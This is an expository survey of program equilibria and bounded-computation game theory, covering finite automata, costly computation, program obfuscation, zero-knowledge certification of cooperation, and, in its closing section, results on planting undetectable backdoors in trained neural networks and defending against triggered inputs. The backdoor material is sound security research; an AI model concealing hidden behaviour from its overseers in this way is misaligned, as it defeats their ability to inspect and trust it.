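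In the take-and-give arrangement, one player starts in the defecting state and the other in the cooperating state. They take turns exploiting each other, so each player's payoff alternates between 3 and −1 and averages 1. If a player defects when it is its turn to cooperate, the opponent stays in its defecting state until the player cooperates.

The 1986 paper requires the machines to be in equilibrium at the start and the players to have no reason to change them later. The show-of-force machines fail the second condition because each player can delete the defecting state after the first round. In the only outcomes that meet both conditions, either both players average 0 or they alternate between exploiting and being exploited, with positive averages that add up to 2. This rules out permanent mutual cooperation, where the averages would add up to 4.

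Regular rounds of mutual defection can't replace the show of force as a way to preserve the threat. A cycle of, say, nine rounds of cooperation and one of defection would keep the defecting state in use, but Rubinstein proves that in any such cycle, at least one player can raise their average payoff by defecting at some point where the cycle calls for cooperation.

Deducting points for each state an automaton uses can also help cooperation when the last round is known. Rubinstein's 1998 book gives an example in which the game ends as soon as either player stops cooperating, so neither player needs a state for punishing the other. Each gets 3 points for every round in which both continue, and a player who stops while the other continues gets 5. Against an opponent who never stops, stopping in round 100, the last round, gains 2 points but takes 99 more states than never stopping. If the deduction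 is at least 2/99 of a point per state, or about 0.02, it is an equilibrium for both players never to stop.

### Which payoffs survive

Abreu and Rubinstein (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, return to ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which each player chooses a machine once and can't change it later. Their restrictions on equilibrium hold as long as players have some preference, however slight, for machines with fewer states.

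In every equilibrium, the two machines have the same number of states, because a player never needs more states than the opponent has. A best response only has to track the state of the opponent's machine and play the right action for each state, so n states are enough against an n-state machine. If one machine were larger, its owner could switch to a smaller one without losing any payoff. Rubinstein's 1998 book adds that each machine's state reveals the other's, so both players can predict the next move perfectly.

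In equilibrium, the players' actions must also change together, so whenever one player repeats an action from an earlier round, the other repeats their own action from that round. Suppose instead that Row cooperates in two successive rounds, using two states to keep count, while Column cooperates in the first and defects in the second. Row could save a state by using Column's switch as the signal to move on. Rubinstein compares this to two paratroopers, where the second has to jump just after the first and can watch the first instead of counting.

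This leaves two patterns of play in the Prisoner's Dilemma: in every round the players choose the same action as each other, or in every round they choose opposite actions. In the first pattern, their average payoffs are equal and lie between 0 and 2. In the second, their average payoffs add up to 2, and both must be positive. On a graph of the two players' average payoffs, these possibilities form two crossing lines.

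Without the penalty for states, equilibrium payoffs fill a region of the graph, up to rounding, because the players can mix all four outcomes in any proportions that give each player at least 0. One such mixture gives Row 0.5 and Column 2.5, the same payoffs as in one of Tennenholtz's program equilibria. These payoffs can't occur in equilibrium when states are penalized, because they are unequal and add up to 3.

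These results depend on how complexity is measured. Banks and Sundaram (1990) study a variation in which players who are indifferent between two machines with equally many states choose the one with fewer transitions between states. Only equilibria of the one-shot game can then appear in any round, so players in the Prisoner's Dilemma always defect. Even a show of force needs transitions that respond to a deviation, and a player can simplify its machine by removing them.

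### How large an advantage wins

Elchanan Ben-Porath's *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1993) shows that in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a player needs vastly more memory than the opponent to predict the opponent's moves and win every round. Suppose Row has n states and Column has m, and they play Matching Pennies forever with no penalty for using more states. If log m is small compared with n, Row can keep the average loss close to zero.

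Row does this by tossing a coin n times and building a machine that repeats the sequence forever. Suppose n = 1,000 and Column's machine has a million states. It starts each pass through the sequence in one of those states. From any given state, the chance that it guesses at least 600 of the 1,000 tosses correctly is below 1 in 400 million, so the chance that it can do so from at least one of the million states is below 1 in 400. Column therefore almost certainly wins less than 0.2 points per round, despite having a thousand times as many states as Row.

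Column's machine can discover a pattern in Row's moves only if it has enough states to test many guesses. Neyman's survey describes a machine that guesses Row's next n moves and the point where they will start to repeat. If the guess is right, Column wins every round from then on. If it is wrong, the machine makes a new guess with a fresh set of n states. Each guess succeeds with probability at least 1/(n · 2^n). Against a ten-state machine, about 300,000 states are enough to succeed around 95% of the time. In general, the number of states Column needs grows exponentially with n.

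Row's protection depends on keeping the machine secret. If Column could read Row's code, as in a program game, Column would need only 1,000 states to store the sequence and win every round. Players don't need this secrecy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a one-state machine that always defects guarantees a payoff of at least 0 against machines of any size. Extra memory therefore doesn't let an opponent punish more harshly.

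### How a weaker player can gain

A larger memory can be a disadvantage when the game isn't zero-sum. In *Bounded versus Unbounded Rationality: The Tyranny of the Weak* (1989), Itzhak Gilboa and Dov Samet match a player who must use a finite automaton against one who can use any strategy. They require the automaton to be *connected*, meaning the opponent can steer it from any state to any other. This excludes permanent retaliation, where a single experimental defection would do lasting damage.

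The stronger player then has a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any other against every connected automaton. It is to experiment until the opponent's machine is clear, and then to play a best response to it. Experimenting may take very long, as with Fortnow and Whang's combination lock, but it doesn't lower a long-run average. The weaker player can foresee this and choose a machine whose best response is to give in. A machine with three states is enough in the Prisoner's Dilemma:

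| State | Plays | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand (start) | D | Share | Demand |
| Share | C | Demand | Penalty |
| Penalty | D | Demand | Penalty |

If the stronger player always cooperates, it alternates between −1 and 2 and averages 0.5. Defecting whenever the machine is in its Share state produces a cycle of −1, 3 and −1, which averages 1/3, and always defecting averages 0. The stronger player therefore does best to cooperate in every round. The weaker player then alternates between 3 and 2 and averages 2.5, more than either would get from mutual cooperation.

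The stronger player would do better if it could commit in advance to rejecting such demands, because the weaker player would then have a reason to choose a more generous machine. But once the weaker player has chosen a machine that makes such demands, the stronger player loses half a point per round by rejecting them.

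## How do costs of computation change which program equilibria can be reached?

The two standard ways to model limited computation are to cap the resources players can use or to penalize their use. Neyman limits automata to a fixed number of states, while Rubinstein lets players use any number but assumes they prefer fewer. These models have opposite effects on cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The cap lets players cooperate in a game with a known end, while the preference for fewer states stops two machines that retaliate permanently from being in equilibrium. Both models also apply to programs that take time to run, toss coins or search for proofs.

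### Paying for computation

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) introduces the cost of computation with a guessing game. A player receives a random odd number and may either say whether it is prime, winning $2 if right and losing $1,000 if wrong, or decline to answer and take $1. If computing is free, the player should always work out the answer. If computing has a cost, the player should decline once the number is so long that testing it costs more than the extra dollar earned by a right answer.

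In Halpern and Pass's general framework, each player chooses a Turing machine, which receives the player's private information but not the opponent's code. A complexity function assigns a number to each machine on each input. The number can stand for running time, memory, length of code, coin tosses, or the effort of replacing a recommended program. Payoffs depend on these numbers as well as on the actions, and Nash equilibrium has its usual definition. Halpern and Pass assume that players know all these numbers and that choosing a machine does not itself lower their payoffs, so the framework leaves out the effort of finding a best response.

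Even a small penalty for computation can leave a game without any equilibrium. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and that a player loses 1 point for using a machine that always makes the same choice and 2 points for using one that randomises. A randomising machine's expected score, before the penalty, is an average of the scores for rock, paper and scissors, so always playing one of those three would score at least as well and lose one point fewer. Neither player would therefore randomise in an equilibrium. But if both machines always make the same choice, at least one player could do better by switching to the choice that beats the other's. The same argument works for any extra penalty on randomising, however small.

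The same failure occurs if only steps after the first 10,000 have a cost. A machine that tosses a fair coin at most T times has 2^T equally likely sequences, and 2^T isn't divisible by 3, so it can't choose rock with probability exactly 1/3. The players can still get extremely close to 1/3 by tossing twice, assigning three of the four results to rock, paper and scissors, and tossing twice more whenever they get two tails. They can give up and play rock after 10,000 tails in a row, which has a probability below 1 in 10^3000.

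Halpern and Pass prove that free randomisation restores equilibrium, even if other computation is costly, provided three conditions hold. The players must choose from a finite set of deterministic machines, their private information must have finitely many possible values, and a program must be able to compute the payoffs and probabilities to any accuracy. If all computation is free, it is enough that private information has finitely many possible values and that the length of each machine's output is limited.

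Costs of computation can also create equilibria. Any strategies that machines can play become an equilibrium if every alternative costs enough, so the framework can't be used to make predictions until someone specifies plausible costs. One example from Halpern and Pass is a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round and a small cost for memory. Their machines receive the opponent's previous move as an input, so tit-for-tat needs no memory. The best reply to it is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains 2 points with their payoffs but requires memory to count the rounds. If each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the gain after 100 rounds is worth about 0.00005 points. If memory costs more than that, two tit-for-tat machines are in equilibrium.

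Rubinstein's penalty has the opposite effect on tit-for-tat because he measures complexity differently. He counts two states for tit-for-tat and one for always cooperating, so a player reduces the penalty by giving up the threat to retaliate. Halpern and Pass count no memory for either strategy.

If the computation needed for prediction lowers a player's payoff, the opponent can get by with less randomness. Halpern and Pass model a tennis player who serves left or right many times but can make only a few coin tosses. The server feeds the tosses into a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short random string into a long one whose next symbol is hard to predict. If such generators exist, as most cryptographers assume, the receiver does best not to try to predict the serves, because the small possible advantage isn't worth the computation. The tosses must stay secret, because a receiver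 who could read them in the server's program could predict every serve by running the generator.

### Payoffs that shrink with running time

Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, studies a program game in which each program receives both programs' texts and payoffs shrink with running time. If a player's program takes t steps, the player's payoff is multiplied by δ^t, where δ is slightly below 1. Fortnow suggests a δ of about 1 − 10^−12. At that value, a player whose program runs for a million steps loses about a millionth of the payoff, and one whose program runs for a trillion steps loses about 63%. Payoffs have to be 0 or more, because discounting would shrink a negative payoff and so reward slow programs. Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 can be made to fit by adding 1 to each, which gives 4, 3, 1 and 0.

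A program that never returns an action gets a payoff of 0, which is also the value that the discounted payoff approaches as running time grows. Fortnow can therefore allow every program, whereas Tennenholtz had to ban loops. This lets a program run its opponent before deciding how to punish it.

Battle of the Sexes shows how an equilibrium in this model works. Suppose that each player gets 2 for going together to their own favourite event, 1 for going together to the other's favourite, and 0 for going alone. The players can share the evenings equally as follows:

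1. Each player tosses a coin and writes the result into an otherwise agreed program.
2. Each program checks that the opponent's text matches the agreed one apart from the coin.
3. If it does, both programs choose Row's favourite event when the coins match and Column's when they differ.
4. If it doesn't, the program runs the opponent's program to the end and takes the action that is worst for the opponent.

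Each player's expected payoff is just under 1.5. Neither player gains by choosing a side instead of tossing the coin, because the other player's fair toss makes both events equally likely. A player who submits a different text gets 0, either because the other program goes to the other event or because the programs run forever.

Fortnow proves a general version for *correlated* plays, which are joint lotteries over pairs of actions. Call a player's secure payoff the most they can guarantee with a non-random action that the opponent sees before choosing. Suppose a correlated play gives each player at least their secure payoff. Then, for any margin ε, there is an equilibrium for some δ close enough to 1 whose expected payoffs are within ε of the lottery's. The theorem also requires that each player could in principle get more than their secure payoff.

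| | Tennenholtz | Fortnow |
|---|---|---|
| Programs allowed | Programs without loops | All programs |
| Cost of time | None | Payoff multiplied by δ^t |
| Where players randomise | Inside the program | When choosing the program |
| Lotteries over outcomes | Each player's action drawn separately | Any joint lottery |
| Punishment | Fixed in advance | Chosen after running the opponent |
| Payoffs reached | Exact | Within any chosen margin |

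In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, these differences add no new average payoffs. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, so the averages depend only on how often each cooperates, and defection is the harshest punishment in both models. The models differ greatly in Matching Pennies, where the winner gets 2 and the loser 0. In Tennenholtz's model, either player can secure an average of 1 by submitting a program that tosses a coin, so no equilibrium gives anyone less. In Fortnow's, programs can't toss coins while running, so a player's program can punish a deviating program by running it, seeing its choice and beating it. This allows equilibrium payoffs close to 1.5 for Row and 0.5 for Column.

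Fortnow also finds an equilibrium in a game that otherwise has none. Two players each name a whole number, and the larger number wins $100. They split the money if they tie. Whatever one player does, the other can almost always win by naming a large enough number. In the discounted game, both can submit a program that names 1 if the opponent's text matches its own, and otherwise runs the opponent's program and names a number one higher. Each player then gets just under $50, and a player who switches to another program gets nothing.

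The discount itself isn't what makes these new outcomes possible. They depend on letting programs run each other and on scoring endless runs as 0. Fortnow gives an example where the discount removes an equilibrium payoff:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 5 | 1, 4 |
| **Down** | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

If running time doesn't reduce payoffs, Row can get 1 and Column 3 in equilibrium. Column always plays Right, Row plays Up two thirds of the time, and Row's program plays Down if Column submits any other program. But Row can also get 1 by playing Up immediately, and can never get more. When running time does reduce payoffs, Row won't take the time to read Column's program, so the threat disappears, Column can safely play Left, and no equilibrium gives payoffs close to 1 and 3.

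Discounting also changes what counts as good play in hard games. Fortnow considers chess with 100 points for a win, 50 for a draw and 1 for a loss. With the suggested δ, a program that wins after more than about 4.6 trillion steps gets less than one that resigns immediately. If perfect play requires searching the whole game, it can't be an equilibrium. Fortnow expects, but doesn't prove, that players will search a few moves ahead and stop when further search would lose more to discounting than it gains, as people and chess programs do.

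### Equilibria in a library of eight programs

DUPOC and CUPOD have a cap on the length of their proofs but pay nothing for searching. Duclaux and colleagues computed every equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which players choose from these two, CooperateBot, DefectBot and four programs that run their opponents:

- **TitForTatBot** runs its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the result.
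- **DBot** runs its opponent against DefectBot and does the opposite.
- **OBot** cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- **EBot** defects if its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise it cooperates if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with Copycat.

The table gives each program's payoff against the three that matter most for cooperation, when proof budgets are large and equal:

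| Program | Against CooperateBot | Against TitForTatBot | Against DUPOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| TitForTatBot | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| DUPOC | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| CUPOD | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| OBot | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| DBot | 3 | −1 | −1, or 2 if a proof fits |
| EBot | 3 | −1 | −1, or 2 if a proof fits |

The last two entries depend on whether DUPOC has a short enough proof that its own search against DefectBot fails, which is an open question. Duclaux and colleagues assume in their main results that there is no such proof.

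The equilibria then form three groups. In the first, both players always cooperate, using DUPOC alone or mixed with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. The second group has only one equilibrium, in which each player submits CooperateBot half the time, OBot a third of the time and EBot a sixth of the time. Both cooperate in 11 out of 18 matches, and each gets an average payoff of 1.5. In the third, both always defect, using DefectBot alone or mixed with OBot, which they submit up to a third of the time.

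The payoffs in the table imply that DUPOC has a share of at least 1/9 in every fully cooperative equilibrium. Let c, t and d be the shares of CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DUPOC. Against this mixture, DefectBot gets 3c and OBot gets 2c + 3t. Neither can get more than 2 in equilibrium, so c is at most 2/3 and t is at most 2d. TitForTatBot and DUPOC therefore make up at least 1/3 of the mixture, and DUPOC makes up at least a third of that part.

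In Duclaux and colleagues' simulated populations, where successful programs spread, all 1,000 runs ended in the first group. CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DUPOC all survived in 955 runs, and DUPOC was the only survivor in eight. DUPOC's final share was never below 15%.

If the short proof exists, only 959 of the 1,000 populations reach full cooperation. DUPOC then cooperates with DBot and EBot and gets 2 from each instead of 3, while they get 2 instead of −1. The other 41 populations were still defecting at the end of the longest simulation. DUPOC gets 0 against both DefectBot and OBot, so its share of such a population can grow only through meetings with its own copies. When that share is one in a billion, its average advantage is two billionths of a point.

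Two more partly cooperative equilibria appear, but no population settled on either. Under the payoffs Duclaux and colleagues give, the fully cooperative group no longer includes some mixtures, though they describe it as unchanged. DBot now gets 3 from CooperateBot and 2 from DUPOC, so it beats any mixture of just those two.

The share of populations that reach full cooperation also depends on which programs are in the library. Under the main assumption, adding two troll programs, one of which defects only against DUPOC, reduces this share to 97.5%. Adding two more proof-based programs brings it back to 100%.

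Deducting even a small amount from a player's payoff for proof search would matter far more than either change, because it would remove every fully cooperative equilibrium in the library. Each of these equilibria includes DUPOC, and the only other programs they use are CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. All three programs cooperate with CooperateBot, so a player using DUPOC could switch to CooperateBot, still get 2 and avoid the deduction. CliqueBot, which isn't in the library, doesn't have this weakness because it defects against CooperateBot. A player who switched programs to avoid a deduction for comparing texts would lose CliqueBot's cooperation.

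### Computable strategies with mistakes

Restricting players to programs can also help single out one payoff from many. *Cooperation and Effective Computability* (Anderlini and Sabourian, 1995) studies games of *common interest*, where one outcome gives every player more than any other outcome does. In stag hunt, for example, both players do best by hunting stag together. When players repeat such a game forever and care only about their long-run average payoffs, they can still get stuck in a worse equilibrium, such as always hunting hare.

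Anderlini and Sabourian restrict players to strategies that a program can play and add small, computable *trembles*, which give some probability to other strategies, as if a player might submit the wrong program by mistake. If the trembles cover enough strategies, then as they become very small, only the best payoff for everyone remains.

The proof relies on a player who uses early moves to signal an intention to cooperate. Anderlini and Sabourian (1997) describe this signal in *Cooperation and Computability in N-Player Games*. Programs can be numbered, so one can list strategies that never settle into cooperation. In the first round, the signalling program runs the first strategy on the list and makes a different move. It does the same with the second strategy in the second round, and so on, and then cooperates forever. This is the contrarian's trick, used here to prove that a player is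 not running any of the listed programs.

Ruling out a finite list of uncooperative strategies is enough. Suppose the trembles give the signalling program a probability of one in a million, and the uncooperative strategies beyond the first 5,000 have a combined probability of one in a billion. After 5,000 rounds of signalling, the opponent must consider future cooperation at least 1,000 times as likely as the alternative. The opponent's best reply is then to cooperate too, and the signalling rounds don't affect the long-run average payoff. An equilibrium with a lower payoff can't last, because either player could gain by signalling. Without trembles, opponents could give the signalling program a probability of zero, and then signalling might never persuade them.

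How long the program signals depends on its own probability, which depends on its code. Anderlini and Sabourian avoid this circularity with the recursion theorem, which also lets CliqueBot use its own text. When there are more than two players, they signal in turn, and each has a reason to signal because doing so leads the next to cooperate. This argument works backwards from the last player, so it fails with infinitely many players. In *Communication, Computability, and Common Interest Games*, Anderlini (1999) proves a similar result for two players who play once but can first communicate as much as they like without penalty.

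None of these results covers the Prisoner's Dilemma, because each player in that game does best by defecting while the other cooperates. Aumann and Sorin obtain a related result for players with bounded recall of past moves, and they call the common-interest condition indispensable.

Evans and Thomas (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment*, argue that Anderlini and Sabourian's result comes from further restrictions on what players may believe. They show that a single strategy can guarantee efficiency if it is among the mistakes players might make ("trembles") and allows for the harshest possible punishment. On their account, the choice of possible mistakes removes the inefficient equilibria, and the limit to computable strategies isn't enough by itself.

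### Why caps add equilibria and prices can remove them

A cap on computation removes some programs but leaves the payoffs of the others unchanged. An equilibrium between two programs survives if both satisfy the cap, because the cap only reduces the alternatives each player could switch to. The cap can also create an equilibrium by excluding a program that a player would have gained by switching to, as in Neyman's games.

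Deducting computation from players' payoffs can add or remove equilibria. It adds one when exploiting the opponent takes more computation than cooperating, as with tit-for-tat, which a player can exploit only by counting rounds. It removes one when a player can save computation by dropping a check or a threat and the opponent will still cooperate. Cooperation based on reading code is therefore most vulnerable to these deductions when programs cooperate with unconditional cooperators, as DUPOC does.

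## How much does source code reveal when it is written to hide its meaning?

Programs that cooperate by reading each other's code need that code to be understandable. A designer can make code hard to understand by using an *obfuscator*, a program that rewrites other programs so that they behave the same but their code reveals as little as possible. Programmers already rename variables and add useless steps to hide what code does, but this only slows a determined reader down. Cryptographers want a method that provably hides how a program works from every reader with realistic computing power.

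### The ideal of a sealed box

The strongest version of this goal comes from Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, a paper that first appeared in 2001. Their obfuscator O turns a program P into a program O(P) and must meet three conditions:

- O(P) returns the same output as P on every input.
- O(P) is at most polynomially longer and slower than P.
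- If a fast reader can answer some yes-or-no question about P from the text of O(P), a fast tester can answer it almost as often just by running P on chosen inputs.

The third condition is the *virtual black box* property. Anything a reader can learn in polynomial time from the obfuscated text, a tester who can only run the program on chosen inputs and see the outputs must also be able to learn in polynomial time. The tester's success rate may be lower than the reader's only by an amount that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the program's length.

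The condition covers only yes-or-no questions because no obfuscator could satisfy a broader one. By copying O(P), a reader can always produce a program that does what P does, but a tester, who can only run P, often can't.

### Why no obfuscator can hide every program

Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator meets all three conditions for all programs. The proof uses two secret random strings, a and b, of k bits each, and two programs that contain them:

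```
Safe(x):
    if x == a:
        return b
    else:
        return 0

Inspector(program):
    if program(a) == b:
        return 1
    else:
        return 0
```

1. A reader who has obfuscated copies of both programs can run Inspector on the text of Safe. Obfuscation preserves behaviour, so Safe still returns b on input a, and Inspector returns 1.
2. Now replace Safe with Zero, a program that returns 0 on every input. Inspector returns 0 on the text of Zero, unless b happens to be 0. The reader can therefore tell Safe from Zero.
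3. A tester without the texts can only try inputs. Safe behaves differently from Zero only on input a, and Inspector returns 1 only for a program that returns b on input a. Each attempt succeeds with a probability of about 1 in 2^k. For k = 100, a million attempts succeed with a probability below 1 in 10^24.
4. The texts therefore answer a question that running the programs can't, so the obfuscator has failed.

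This argument uses two programs, but a switch can join them into one. `Joined(0, x)` runs Safe on x, and `Joined(1, x)` runs Inspector on x. A reader sets the switch each way to get the two halves, then runs the second on the text of the first. (Inspector must give up on its input after a fixed number of steps, because the input might run forever. The second condition guarantees that an obfuscated Safe finishes in time.)

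The proof works because a program's source code can be given to another program as input, which isn't possible if one can only run the program and see its outputs. In every match of a program game, each player's program receives its opponent's source code as input.

The proof is harder for *circuits*, which are programs that accept only inputs of one fixed length, because the obfuscated Safe may be too long for Inspector to read. Barak and colleagues solved this with encryption that lets a reader work through Safe one step at a time on encrypted values. They also built circuits with a particular bit of source code that a tester can't learn, although a reader can recover the complete source code from any circuit that behaves the same. Even an obfuscator with unlimited computing time can't hide the code of these circuits. Building them requires *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute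 but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe that these functions exist.

Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived". The theorem does not rule out hiding a particular useful program, and cryptographers had already found ways to hide some very simple programs, such as one that accepts a single secret password.

The same construction bears on an analogue of Rice's theorem for fast programs. Every behavioural property of a circuit can be decided by trying all its inputs, but this may take far too long. The analogue is the conjecture that if a fast program can decide a behavioural property by reading a circuit, a fast program can also decide it by running the circuit without reading it. Barak and colleagues left this conjecture open but, assuming one-way functions exist, refuted a more general version in which the deciding program only has to be right about circuits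 of certain kinds.

### A weaker kind of hiding that works

*Indistinguishability obfuscation* gives a weaker guarantee. If two circuits have the same size and behave the same on every input, no fast algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. A player could therefore hide whether it submitted a well-known circuit or one of the same size that uses a secret method to reach the same actions.

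Barak and colleagues showed that an obfuscator of this kind exists, though it is very slow. It goes through all circuits of the given size in alphabetical order and outputs the first that behaves like the original. It therefore gives the same output for any two circuits of that size that behave alike. But that output may be easy to read, so the definition doesn't guarantee that anything in particular stays hidden.

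An efficient indistinguishability obfuscator is nevertheless about as good as any other obfuscator. Suppose another method hides a detail of P. Applying the indistinguishability obfuscator to that method's output keeps the detail hidden. If P is padded to the size of that output and obfuscated directly, a reader can't distinguish the two results, so the direct result hides the detail too.

For years nobody could build an efficient version from assumptions that cryptographers trusted. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, did so for all circuits of polynomial size. Their proof assumes that four problems stay hard even for attackers with far more than polynomial time:

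- solving linear equations modulo a large prime when the equations contain small random errors
- solving such equations when only a small share of them contain errors, but of any size
- distinguishing random bits from the output of a very simple generator, in which each output bit depends on a fixed number of input bits
- telling certain related elements from random ones in paired algebraic groups of a kind that cryptographers build from elliptic curves

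The overhead of obfuscation remains enormous. According to the overview in *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026), one early line of constructions turned a formula of size s into an obfuscated program whose size grew as s^10.92, which later work reduced to s^5. At s = 1,000, even s^5 is 10^15. The construction by Jain and colleagues has polynomial overhead, but not the nearly linear overhead desirable in a practical tool. Diamond iO, a design from 2025, replaces layers of repeated encryption with matrix operations that require less computation. PSE's *Machina iO*, the roadmap of an Ethereum Foundation team trying to build a working version, lists obfuscation of at least 64 bits among its aims for 2026 and puts completion at 10%.

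Circuits have fixed input lengths, which is a further difficulty in a program game because a player's program must read opponents' programs of any length. *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO* (Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) constructs obfuscation for Turing machines with inputs of unlimited length, using weaker assumptions than earlier constructions. The guarantee covers only pairs of machines that can be proved equivalent in a particular weak theory of arithmetic.

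### What hiding costs a player

Obfuscation doesn't change what a program does, so an opponent such as Copycat can still run the obfuscated program on its own text and see whether it returns C, though this takes more time.

Programs that look for proofs lose more when an opponent's code is obfuscated. A practical version of DUPOC would defect against an obfuscated cooperator, which would then get −1 instead of 2, or 0 if it foresaw this and defected too. Hiding is therefore worthwhile against such an opponent only if the secret is worth more than 2 points.

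Obfuscation is less effective against the idealised DUPOC(k), which finds any proof of cooperation that fits within k symbols. Obfuscated code often has a fairly short proof, which states that the obfuscator produces this code from program q with certain random choices, that the obfuscator preserves behaviour, and that q cooperates. A search through every text of k symbols would eventually reach it. A search with limited time would have to guess the original program and the random choices, which obfuscation is meant to make infeasible.

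The designer already has this proof, but handing it over would reveal q, so the designer must convince the opponent that the proof exists without showing it.

### Certifying cooperation without showing the code

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s. To use it in a game, a player first publishes a *commitment* to its program, a string that fixes the program's text without revealing it. The player then proves in zero knowledge that it knows a program matching the commitment and a proof, at most k symbols long, that this program cooperates.

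A program can quickly check a proposed solution to this statement, and any statement of that kind can be translated into a colouring puzzle. The puzzle consists of points, some of them joined by lines, and the task is to give each point one of three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The puzzle has a solution exactly when the statement is true, and a player who knows the program and the proof can work out the colouring. The two sides then repeat these steps:

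1. The prover shuffles the three colours at random and commits to the colour of each point separately.
2. The verifier picks one line.
3. The prover opens the commitments for the two points at its ends, and the verifier checks that their colours differ.

If the statement is false, every colouring has at least one bad line. With 1,000 lines, a cheating prover has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of being caught in each round, and about a two in a billion chance of surviving 20,000 rounds. An honest prover reveals only two different colours, chosen at random and reshuffled each time, so the verifier learns nothing about the colouring as a whole.

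For this to work, the rules of the game must provide a referee who makes sure that the program in the commitment is the one that plays. Otherwise, a player could certify a program that cooperates and submit one that defects. Programs that can't exchange thousands of messages need a version in which the verifier's choices come from a random string that both sides trust or from a cryptographic hash function. The designer must also find a proof of cooperation to hide, and zero knowledge neither guarantees that one exists nor shortens the search for it.

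Two players who both hide their code also need a rule that doesn't mention the opponent's text. They could use this one:

```
CertifiedBot(certificate):
    if certificate is valid:
        return C
    else:
        run secret code
```

Here a valid certificate proves that its owner's program "cooperates with every opponent that has a valid certificate". The definition refers to itself, but the recursion theorem allows this. Two players with valid certificates both cooperate and get 2. If the secret code defects, a player who switches to a program without a certificate gets at most 0, so neither player gains by switching. The certified property is easy to prove because it follows from the program's first two lines, whatever the secret code contains. Unlike two CliqueBots, these players need to agree only on what counts as a certificate.

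### Testing without reading

A player who gets neither the code nor a certificate may still be able to test the opponent's program before the match. Tests on random inputs can show that defection is rare, but not that it never happens. If a program defects on one input in a million, a thousand random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding a defection, and three million have about a 95% chance. If the program defects only when it reads one particular 100-bit string, no feasible number of random tests will find it. In ordinary code, a reader would see the comparison with that string immediately.

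Source code reveals no more about a program's behavior than running it does if a tester can work out everything the program does from a manageable number of inputs. Barak and colleagues point out that nothing is left to hide in that case, because the tester could write an equivalent program.

Duclaux and colleagues study every degree of access to an opponent's code, from none to the full text. In their model, each program receives a signal about its opponent, which might be the full code, the results of some tests, or only the name of the company that made it. A player has *undetectable deviations* if, for every program p it might submit, every signal s it might receive, and every action x, there is another program that sends the opponent the same signal as p but plays x on receiving s.

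If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of equilibria in which neither player randomises are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the ordinary game. Suppose two programs are in equilibrium but Row's action is not a best reply to Column's. Row could switch to a program that sends Column the same signal and plays a better action. Column's program would receive the same input and play the same action, so Row would gain, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium. Conversely, programs that always play their part of a pure Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game are in equilibrium, whatever the signals are.

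In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium if the programs learn nothing about each other. Suppose instead that each program learns only the length of its opponent's text, and both players submit 500-character programs that cooperate with any opponent of that length. Row can switch to DefectBot, which always defects, and add comments until it has 500 characters. Column's program still cooperates, so Row gets 3 instead of 2. But in stag hunt, hunting stag together is already an equilibrium of the ordinary game, so it remains one even if the players learn nothing about each other.

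Reading the full text rules out undetectable deviations, because any change to a program changes the signal. Obfuscation by itself doesn't make deviations undetectable, as long as the opponent has time to run the program on the input it will receive in the match. If the opponent lacks that time and can't analyse the code, a player could switch from C to D unnoticed, which is close to the situation in the theorem.

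Between these extremes, a program needs a rule for how much uncertainty to accept. Duclaux and colleagues adapt DUPOC so that it adds up the probabilities of all the programs that fit the signal and provably cooperate with it, then cooperates if the total reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 75%, it cooperates when the signal leaves an 80% chance of a proven cooperator and a 20% chance of DefectBot. It will sometimes get −1 against DefectBot, so it loses the original DUPOC's guarantee. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, greater transparency increased how much cooperation equilibria could sustain and how much emerged in simulated populations.

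### Hidden behaviour in trained networks

The code of a trained neural network consists largely of numbers, and having all of them may not be enough to find hidden behaviour. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that whoever trains a model can give it behaviour that no efficient test will detect. For users who can only query the model, the proof needs only the assumption that one-way functions exist. For users who can inspect the numbers, the results cover only networks with a single hidden layer. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends these results to deep networks and to testers with unlimited computing power.

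These theorems concern whether a model contains hidden behaviour anywhere. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) ask whether a defender can recognise a dangerous input when it arrives. In their game, an attacker picks a function with yes-or-no outputs from a known class. A trigger input is then chosen at random. The attacker replaces the function with another from the same class that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a small share ε of all inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and must say which.

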